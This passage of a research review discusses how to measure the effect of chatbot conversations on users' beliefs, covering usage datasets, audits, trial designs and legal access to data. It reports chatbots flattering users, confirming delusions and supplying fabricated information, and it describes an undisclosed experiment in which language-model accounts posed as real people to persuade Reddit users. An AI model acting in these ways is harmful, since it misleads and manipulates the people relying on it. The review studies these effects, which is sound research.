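WildChat also makes it hard to follow one person over time. Researchers can link conversations only through a scrambled version of the user's IP address, which several people may share. After some cleaning, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Daily numbers later spiked so sharply that the study uses only conversations from before September 2024.

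Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to find political messages in WildChat and two other public collections.

| Collection | How the conversations became public | Conversations | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users agreed in exchange for free access | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Users accepted the terms of a site for comparing models | 991,075 | 3.9% |
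| ShareChat | Users created a public link | 129,337 | 18.7% |

The high figure for ShareChat probably reflects what people choose to publish. Zu also defines politics broadly, counting a conversation as political if a single message from the user concerns government or public power, such as a question about how a welfare benefit works. Only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 630 of all its conversations, were about elections and voting. Across the three collections, users asked for information or an explanation in 65% of political messages, and expressed an opinion or argued in 9%.

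The labels contain errors, and the error rate across WildChat is uncertain. On 3,000 messages that people had also labelled, the main model found 92% of the political ones, and 77% of its political labels were correct. But it labelled 21% of the non-political test messages as political. If it had done so across all of WildChat, the political share would be far above 3.3%. The test messages were therefore harder to label than usual, and the 77% may not apply to the full collection.

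Zu classified users' messages and ignored the replies, so the study shows how often people gave a chatbot an opening to influence their politics, but not what the chatbot told them.

Even a change in users' own messages can have causes outside the chat. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, Americans' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while messages from other countries showed no similar shift.

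Donated chat histories contain both sides of every conversation and come from known individuals. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete ChatGPT histories so that outside researchers could judge the health advice they had received. The volunteers came from a crowdwork platform and are not representative of their countries' populations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Many people also refuse to donate or drop out. In the project behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) completed the study and donated their history.

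### What OpenAI counts and publishes

OpenAI can draw its samples from ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the study drew 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. A language model classified each message by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the team checked its labels against human judgments of WildChat conversations.

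Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This understates how often people discuss personal decisions, because a question about changing jobs could count as practical guidance. The published topics are even less useful for measuring political conversations, because a question about a candidate would probably count as seeking information, along with questions about recipes and products.

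OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of messages are about healthcare, and that one in four weekly users asks about it each week. A small share of messages can involve a large share of users because most people who ask about health also ask about many other things.

Results also depend on whether a study samples conversations or messages. The 2025 study sampled conversations and then took a message from each, but OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that the company later began sampling messages directly. The newer method gives long conversations more weight, which changed some shares. The difference could be large for politics, since Zu found political content in 12.4% of WildChat conversations with at least 11 user messages but only 2.6% of those with one.

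Outsiders can download and freely reuse OpenAI's monthly statistics, which now run to September 2026, but they cannot read the messages or sort them into their own categories, such as voting advice. The company adds a little random noise to the statistics to protect privacy. Under the methodology in place in early 2026, the sample left out users under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. The statistics therefore cannot show how often teenagers ask about self-harm, and they may miss the conversations that adults most want to hide.

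Some of the company's figures are hard to check even for plausibility. The healthcare report mentions "billions of messages each week". Zu cites an OpenAI figure of 18 billion messages a week on all subjects in July 2025, and 5% of that is only 0.9 billion. Use may have grown a lot in six months, or the share may be well above 5%, but the report does not give a method that would let a reader check.

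### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

Anthropic looked for influence in 1.5 million conversations on its consumer website for Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the "disempowerment potential" of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, based on the risk that a conversation distorts a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

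About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An audit that sampled prompts in proportion to ordinary use would therefore draw about 40% of them from software development, where the problem is rare.

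Because the raters read Claude's replies as well as the users' messages, these figures measure exposure. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. In the action cases, for example, users expressed regret at having sent a message that Claude had drafted. These signs are evidence of uptake, and some come close to evidence about belief.

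The study lacks a counterfactual. In the most common pattern, users actively sought confirmation and built on it, so many may have held the false belief before they opened the chat. Some would have found encouragement on a web forum instead. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound, because people who come to regret a decision may never return to tell Claude. That is a fair point about missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the figures. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about two fifths of the 0.048% it flagged.

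More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this measure would count a moderate case rated as severe as agreement, so the validation does not show how common such errors are. Others can run the same classification on WildChat because the team published its prompts, but nobody outside Anthropic can run it on the original conversations.

The records contain one warning for companies that train chatbots on users' approval. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

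### From a rate to a number of people

Sharma and colleagues show why a rate below one in a thousand can still matter. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000 conversations. Turning conversations into people takes one more number, the average count of such conversations per person who has any:

people reached = users × conversations per user × rate ÷ conversations per person reached

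Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 50 million users who average 20 conversations a month, and that it endorses a false belief in one conversation out of 2,000. That makes 500,000 such conversations a month. If no user has more than one, they involve 500,000 people, or 1% of users. If they occur mostly among people who return to the same delusion night after night, and the average is 25 per person, they involve 20,000 people.

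Neither number measures how many people changed their minds. If the endorsement changes the beliefs of 2% of the people it reaches, it persuades 10,000 of the 500,000 people in the first case and 400 of the 20,000 in the second. But someone who hears the same endorsement 25 times may be much more likely to believe it. If it persuades half of the people in the second case, the total is again 10,000. The rate per conversation is the same in all of these scenarios. It also gives equal weight to a user who gets the date of a battle wrong and one who stops taking medication.

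Repeat exposure may be increasing for many users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. It does not report how often they returned to the same subject.

Like the few heavy viewers of extremist videos on YouTube, the 20,000 people in the second case would be easy for a trial to miss. They are 0.04% of 50 million, so a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would probably include none of them.

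### British voters who asked a chatbot

Surveys count people rather than conversations. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,499 people in the UK about the week before the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had sought political information relevant to their vote, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. Elections can be the subject of a tiny share of conversations even when this many people ask about them, because the survey counts anyone who asked even once. The survey relies on respondents' memory and did not measure what the chatbots answered.

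UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports randomized trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines on a seven-point scale. They researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive.

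These trials measure the last step, the effect on beliefs, and their comparison with web search is realistic for anyone who would otherwise have searched the web. For a voter who would otherwise have looked nothing up, the better comparison is with the subjects that participants did not research, where beliefs changed less. A limitation is that the researchers chose the subject and had people study it, whereas someone at home might ask one leading question and stop reading after the first line.

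The results are good evidence that a short session with a 2025-era chatbot did not leave people worse informed than a search engine would have. They don't conflict with the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, because a chatbot can teach someone true facts that all favour one side, improving their score on the claims while also shifting their opinion.

### Trials that last for days or weeks

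*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

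After adjustment for time spent chatting, people who used either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The adjustment makes this comparison less reliable, because the assigned version affected how long people chatted. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive-voice group 6.2. People who chatted for longer also ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after accounting for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the chatting.

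Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT with each other but can't show how using ChatGPT compares with using no chatbot. Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop. The free-choice group came closest to ordinary use, although fewer than half of all participants used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week before the trial.

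None of the four outcomes is a belief about politics, health or the wider world. A later paper from the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), comes closer by examining whether people would take a personal problem to an AI or to a human. It concludes that AI emotional support shifts this preference even in people who did not choose to seek it. This is a change in attitude over weeks, but only towards AI itself.

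In *Tailored to you*, a five-day Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's knew the participant's answers to a long survey, and the third had no personal information. Repeated contact had more effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. An auditor who tests only new accounts might therefore miss a change in the user that occurs even when the chatbot remembers nothing.

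The evidence on repeated contact is weaker than the evidence on personalization. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but everyone had five sessions, so the effect of repetition can only be estimated by comparing the same people on different days. They also excluded anyone who missed a session. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to miss one, excluding them would make repeated use look more appealing than it is. As in the British trials, the researchers also chose the subjects.

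Fewer studies have tracked political attitudes over time. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) includes a longitudinal experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot representing the other party or to a conversation about cats and dogs. The neutral conversation helps separate the effect of the political content from the effect of chatting itself. But the researchers arranged these conversations too, and the trials that lasted for weeks did not measure political beliefs.

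Giving participants more freedom would make a trial more realistic but its results harder to interpret. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, not the effect of what the person and the chatbot then write. In its example, a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist might calm the conversation down while the troll makes it worse, so comparing polite and rude transcripts would partly mean comparing therapists with trolls. In a month of free use, people would also decide whether to raise politics at all. A trial could still estimate how access to one chatbot rather than another affects their beliefs, but the transcripts alone could not show which replies were responsible.

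## Study designs that would link chatbot audits to belief change

Audits, chat records and persuasion experiments have mostly covered different people, months and chatbot versions. Researchers could connect them more closely with five designs, which differ in what the researchers vary.

| Design | What researchers vary | What they measure | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of donated conversations | Chatbot version or memory | The next reply | Served output, for things people really ask |
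| Human test of an audited behaviour | Whether the chatbot shows the behaviour | Beliefs after a conversation | Effect on beliefs, in a set task |
| Altered replies in daily use | Which replies a person gets for weeks | Conversations, and beliefs over months | Exposure, uptake and effect on beliefs, for volunteers |
| Invitation to use or switch a chatbot | Who gets the invitation | Use and beliefs | Total effect of access, for people who respond |
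| Company experiment with outside analysts | Version of the product | Logs and survey answers | All four, if users answer the surveys |

### Replaying real conversations

In a replay study, users donate their chat histories and researchers choose a turn in each one. They send everything up to that point to two versions of a chatbot and compare the next replies. The versions might use different models, or the same model with and without a remembered fact about the user. If g(A, h) is the score of version A's reply to history h (for example, 1 if it endorses a false claim and 0 if it doesn't), the researchers estimate

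average of g(A, h) − g(B, h) over the donated histories

Researchers give every history to both versions of the chatbot, so both are tested on the same users, as with the counterfactual bots on YouTube. They need several replies per history because chatbots answer partly at random. They should also alternate between versions in case the company updates one of them. Huang accessed the models through an outside service that could not guarantee a fixed version, and two batches of tests with one simulator gave different estimates.

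A replay improves on a scripted audit because real users wrote the questions, but the comparison between chatbot versions is valid for only one reply. Suppose a user complains about a landlord, the original chatbot agrees, and the user asks for an angry letter. If the other version had defended the landlord, the user might have argued or left. The recorded request would no longer fit the conversation, and the researchers don't know what the user would have done instead. They could let a simulated user continue, but it may react differently from a person.

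The original chatbot also influences which conversations continue long enough to include later turns. Someone who wrote ten messages to it might have given up after three with another version. Researchers can avoid this problem by replaying only opening messages, but they then miss any behaviour that develops later in a conversation.

### Testing the audited behaviour on people

Researchers can test whether a chatbot behaviour affects people by building two chatbots that differ in it and randomly assigning participants to one of them. They first audit commercial products to measure how often the behaviour occurs, so that one of the two chatbots can match that rate. They measure participants' beliefs before the conversation, directly after it and some weeks later, and check the transcripts for other differences between the chatbots. The sycophancy study by Cheng and colleagues paired an audit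 with experiments in this way, but it lacked a neutral chatbot, which a new study should add.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, added a record of what participants did with the answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

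People with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Checking depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots. Some participants always checked and others never did. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to do this, so the difference may come from the kind of people who chose to check.

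The extension measures uptake better than asking people afterwards whether they checked. The rest of the setting was artificial. Each page displayed the chatbot's answer whether or not the participant had asked for it, and few people have a prior opinion about forest area per person that an answer could change. With about 100 people per chatbot, a simple comparison of averages reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, although asking each person six questions makes somewhat smaller differences detectable.

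This design measures the effect on beliefs, but only in a task that the researchers set. It can also fail if the instruction meant to change one behaviour changes others. For example, a chatbot told to flatter less may also write shorter replies or give more evidence, and the researchers would then attribute the effect to the wrong behaviour.

### Altering replies in daily use

A longer trial would let participants bring their own questions. It could proceed as follows:

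1. Researchers recruit people who already use a chatbot, explain that software may alter some of its replies, and survey their beliefs.
2. They randomly assign each person to ordinary or altered replies and keep the assignment for several weeks.
3. With consent, they record the conversations, including whether people follow links or ask for more.
4. They repeat the survey at the end and again some months later.

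The researchers randomly assign people rather than individual replies because beliefs last from one day to the next. Randomizing each reply would show how it affects the next message, but by the end everyone would have received a mixture of both kinds of reply.

A browser extension can pass each reply to a second model, which removes something such as flattery before the participant sees it. This keeps the commercial product's memory and hidden instructions in place, but participants can still read unaltered replies in the phone app. Researchers could instead offer free use of their own chat program, as WildChat did, and connect it to a company's model through its API. This program works on phones and lets the researchers write the system prompt, but it starts without the participant's saved memories. Participants may also keep using their usual chatbot for private matters, and those conversations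 could influence them most.

This design can measure exposure, uptake and the effect on beliefs in the same people but, like the feed trials, only in volunteers, who here must let researchers read and alter their conversations. If more people quit the group with altered conversations than the other group, the two may no longer be comparable at the final survey.

### Inviting people to use or switch a chatbot

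An encouragement study leaves the replies alone. Researchers survey a sample of people, invite a random half to use a chatbot or to switch to a different one, perhaps with a free subscription, and later survey everyone again. They also record who used what. The effect of using the chatbot is then

(average belief if invited − average belief if not invited) ÷ (share using it if invited − share using it if not invited)

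If the invitation raises the share of people who use the chatbot by 30 percentage points and shifts average belief by 0.015 SD, the effect among those who used it because they were invited is 0.015 ÷ 0.30, or 0.05 SD. The average shift is calculated over everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation. Comparing users with non-users would mix the chatbot's effect with the reasons people chose to use it.

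The division is valid only if the invitation affects beliefs through chatbot use alone and doesn't put anyone off using the chatbot. An invitation that mentions the coming election could break the first condition by making people follow the news more closely. The result also applies only to people who use a chatbot because they were invited. It leaves out people who never would and people who would anyway, who probably include most of the heaviest users.

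Encouragement studies come closest to showing how access to a chatbot affects people, because participants decide when to use it and what to ask. But the result combines the effects of everything about the product. If beliefs change, researchers would need to look for the cause in conversations donated by participants, which could suggest a cause but not establish it.

### How many people a trial needs

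The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each of two equal groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 SD requires about 6,300 people per group. The feed trials suggest that this is a reasonable target, since their significant effects on political attitudes ranged from about 0.03 to 0.12 SD. An effect of 0.027 SD, the average that Stray and colleagues found for polarization, would require about 21,500.

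If an invitation changes chatbot use for only 30% of people, the difference between the groups falls from 0.05 to 0.015 SD. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it rises to about 70,000 people per group.

| Effect on people whose use changes | Everyone's use changes | 30% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 4,400 | 39,000 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 17,000 | 157,000 |
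| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 70,000 | 628,000 |

Topics that people rarely ask chatbots about weaken a trial in the same way. About 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information before the 2024 election. If altered replies shifted those voters' opinions by 0.2 SD and affected nobody else, the average shift across all eligible voters would be 0.026 SD. A trial with randomly chosen voters would then need about 23,000 people per group. Recruiting only people who already ask chatbots about politics would reduce this to about 390, but the result would apply only to them.

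The baseline survey makes a trial more precise because it accounts for much of the variation between people. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which reduces it from 6,300 to about 2,300. A correlation that high is realistic for settled attitudes, such as the ones Chen and colleagues measured twice in their YouTube study. Opinions on an unfamiliar policy are probably less stable.

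Dropout increases the number of people researchers must recruit. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 22% of the people who installed the extension answered the last survey. At that rate, researchers would need over 10,000 installations per group to finish with 2,300 people in each. A larger sample would not correct any bias caused by differences between the people who stay and those who drop out.

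### Experiments inside the company

Only the company can randomize versions of its product across millions of ordinary accounts. In a credible trial, outside researchers choose the outcomes, register the protocol and analyse the data, while the company assigns the versions and delivers the surveys. The contract should also require the company to provide a dated list of every other change to the product during the trial, to help avoid a dispute like the one over Meta's emergency changes during the Facebook trial.

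A trial with a million people per group could detect an effect of 0.004 SD. If only 2% answer the survey, each group shrinks to 20,000 and the smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.03 SD. That is still smaller than most academic trials could detect, but people who answer surveys inside an app may differ from those who dismiss them.

Researchers could also use company logs to find rare kinds of users, such as people who return to the same delusion every night. If they make up 0.04% of users, a group of a million contains 400 of them, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD if all of them answered.

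This design could cover all four steps, but it depends on the company's cooperation throughout. The company might agree to study only questions whose answers would not harm it, or stop the trial when early results look bad. An outside team can reduce these risks by publishing a protocol and getting the company to agree that the team may publish whatever it finds. The team's own test accounts in each group would help it check that the company delivered the versions as promised, but it could not fully verify this.

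### Combining an audit, records and an experiment

When a single trial is impossible, researchers can combine an audit, chat records and a human experiment. They divide conversations into types and calculate

average effect per conversation = sum over types of (share of conversations × change in output × response to that change)

The shares come from records of real use, the changes in output come from an audit (ideally a replay), and the responses come from an experiment with people. The table uses invented figures for a new chatbot version that gives more one-sided replies about a carbon tax. The response is how much a person's support for the tax changes, on a 100-point scale, when they get a one-sided reply instead of a balanced one.

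| Type of conversation | Share of conversations | Increase in one-sided replies | Response to a one-sided reply | Effect per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 0.1% | 30 points | 5 points | 0.0015 points |
| Parties and elections | 0.2% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.0008 points |
| Other news | 2% | 10 points | 0.5 points | 0.0010 points |

The sum is 0.0033 points per conversation. For people who average 20 conversations a month, that comes to 0.066 points a month if the effects add up and don't fade. The audit's largest change is in conversations about the tax, but these contribute less than half of the total because they are uncommon.

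The main assumption is that the output affects beliefs only through the measured feature, here one-sidedness. If the new version is also warmer, and warmth makes people accept wrong answers as it did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the calculation misses that influence. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that companies could assess a model's likely impact before release if some behaviour in transcripts proved strongly associated with the model's effect on people. Their count of manipulative cues did not reliably predict belief change, so it would be a poor measure to use in this calculation.

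The three sources must also cover the same kinds of users. People who bring up the tax themselves may respond differently from paid volunteers in an experiment. Multiplying averages taken across all users may give the wrong result, so researchers should estimate all three quantities within groups of similar users.

Errors also accumulate: if three independent estimates each have a standard error of 30%, the standard error of their product is a little over 50%. The best check is a trial in which people use the old and new versions of the chatbot and researchers compare the measured effect with the predicted one. If the two clearly differ, the researchers have probably missed a feature or measured the response in the wrong people.

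### Calibrating simulated users with human participants

A human sample can also correct a simulation. Suppose researchers have background information on 5,500 people and simulate a conversation with a chatbot for each of them. They then ask 500 of these people, chosen at random, to talk to the chatbot themselves. The corrected estimate is

average simulated change in the other 5,000 + average of (real change − simulated change) in the 500

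Suppose researchers have simulated answers for 5,000 people, and both simulated and real answers for another 500. If the average simulated change is 8 points among the 5,000 and 7.5 among the 500, but the real change among the 500 is 3, the simulation overstates the change among the 500 by 4.5 points. Subtracting that error from 8 gives an estimate of 3.5 points. This method, called prediction-powered inference, treats the real answers of the 5,000 as missing data. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) concludes that synthetic answers without such a correction cannot support claims about a population.

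The estimate is valid even with a poor simulator, as long as both samples come from the same population. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that the language model must not have learned from the answers in either sample. Public collections such as WildChat might not meet this condition. Huang notes that the simulators may have seen those conversations in training, although none of the simulators' messages reproduced the real user's next message.

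How much the simulation helps depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated changes across individuals. With n human participants, N other simulated people and the best weighting of the predictions, the study is as precise as one with

n ÷ (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + n))

human participants. In this example, a correlation of 0.1 makes 500 people worth about 505, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,900. With 0.45, the correlation Han and colleagues found between scores for real and simulated debaters, they are worth about 613. A simulator of that quality saves about 110 interviews. Simulating a million people instead of 5,000 would raise the figure only to about 627.

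Researchers who compare chatbots need human participants for each one, because a simulator's error can differ between chatbots. In Huang's study, giving GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' messages improved its average rate of pushback but not its sensitivity to being contradicted, and examples from matching situations worked no better than random ones. A correction for the simulator's error estimated with one chatbot may therefore be wrong for another.

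Human participants are most useful where the simulator predicts badly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys with answers from both people and a model to predict which new questions will have the largest remaining errors, then assigning more of the human sample to those questions. An auditor could do the same with conversation topics once enough paired studies of people and simulated users exist.

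### Consent and harm

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. Without telling the forum's users or moderators, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

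The setting was more natural than a paid survey, and a draft reported that the AI comments earned these marks three to six times as often as human ones. But the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and a public mark does not show a lasting change of mind. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, a university ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

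The researchers argued that a realistic test required people to be unaware of it. This concern is reasonable because people who expect manipulation may resist it. However, most participants in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect even though they had agreed to altered feeds. Chatbot users could similarly agree to altered replies and learn only at the end which feature was under study.

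Akbulut and colleagues used paid volunteers and submitted their plans to an internal Google DeepMind ethics board chaired by independent academics. At the end, participants watched a video and read a text about what had happened, then had to take a quiz to show they understood. The team considers causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they measured minor outcomes as indicators of more serious ones. This protects participants, but it leaves open whether someone who gives up a small bonus would also give up a medical treatment.

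Trials in daily use carry greater risks because people may act on an altered reply about medication or debt. One safeguard is to randomly assign people to either the existing product or a version that seems safer. If an audit finds that a chatbot flatters its users, one group can keep the ordinary product while the other gets a less flattering version. Comparing the groups still estimates the effect of the excess flattery, and nobody gets a worse chatbot than before. For the same reason, researchers should not invite voters to seek advice from a chatbot that an audit has found unreliable, but they could invite some of its users to try StemWijzer instead. Researchers should leave replies about suicide or other emergencies unchanged.

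Donated conversations may describe a partner, patient or colleague who never agreed to take part, and replaying them sends that text to another AI company. Researchers can remove identifying details, run a model on their own computers where possible, and limit what they publish. Huang plans to release conversation identifiers, labels and simulated messages, but no text from the original conversations.

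### Access to ChatGPT's data in Europe

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the additional duties that come with this designation apply from January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers cannot yet rely on them.

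Article 40(4) will let officially vetted researchers request OpenAI's data to study risks such as harm to elections, minors or mental health. Article 40(12) covers a wider group, including non-profit researchers, but only for data that is publicly accessible on the service (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Most chatbot conversations are private, so Article 40(12) will help little with measuring exposure.

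It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because it now has search functions and the DSA has no category for AI platforms. OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission does not appear to have separated search from chat. They argue that even if the chat function falls outside the designation, it could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Until regulators or courts settle this, a request about the news sites ChatGPT cites seems safer than one about months of personal advice.

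A successful request could provide the share of each conversation type, which the combining formula needs, and perhaps records for a replay. It would not provide data on users' beliefs, because OpenAI's logs do not contain any, and Article 40 does not oblige a company to run an experiment. The designation applies only to ChatGPT, so researchers who study other chatbots still need donated histories or permission from the companies that run them.

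### American lawsuits over outside audits

In the United States, auditors' main risk comes from platforms' terms of service, which often prohibit automated data collection. X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which later tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts, for scraping posts to study hate speech. A district court dismissed the case in March 2024. According to the digital-rights group EFF, which supports CCDH in the case, the judge wrote that the suit "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled.

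The same court's decision in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity may help researchers who use browser extensions. Amazon had tried to stop Perplexity's AI assistant from shopping on its site for users. On 4 August 2026, the court held that, under the main federal computer-crime law, the user rather than Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Researchers could make a similar argument about an extension that runs on a participant's computer at the participant's request. But the court limited its decision to the facts before it and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through terms of service. A chatbot company might therefore be able to close participants' accounts even if it has no computer-crime claim against the researchers.

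X's lawsuit against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, concerns a test account. In November 2023, the group published screenshots of advertisements from companies such as IBM and Apple next to pro-Nazi posts. X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old to avoid a filter for new users. According to X, the account followed only 30 others, all of them extremists or large advertisers, whereas a typical active user followed 219. X also alleges that Media Matters scrolled and refreshed until the account was receiving 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as a typical user.

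These are one party's allegations, but they show how an audit can correctly report what a platform served and still mislead readers about how often real users saw it. In its complaint, X doesn't deny that the advertisements appeared beside the posts. It objects that Media Matters left out how it had obtained these pairings and how rare they were, about one in 110 million of the posts and advertisements that X served that day. X says that nobody except Media Matters saw the IBM, Comcast and Oracle pairings. If so, the screenshots show that X's safeguards could fail, but not that ordinary users saw the result. Auditors can prevent much of this confusion by publishing the account's settings and the number of attempts with their findings.

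No court has decided whether Media Matters misled anyone. In July 2025, a federal appeals court told the Texas trial court to reconsider whether to move the case to California (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid*, 2025). A year later, the case was still in Texas and both sides were gathering evidence. In April 2026, the judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). In July, the judge ordered X to produce public posts that X had deleted, but not those that users had deleted (Mealey's, *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute*, 2026).

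The report also led X to sue in Ireland and Singapore, and it led to investigations by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri and the Federal Trade Commission. Federal courts blocked all three investigations for the time being, and the Commission later withdrew its demand for documents (ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026)). The foreign lawsuits can continue because an appeals court found that Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the fight (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)). Few academic teams could afford that, even if they eventually won.
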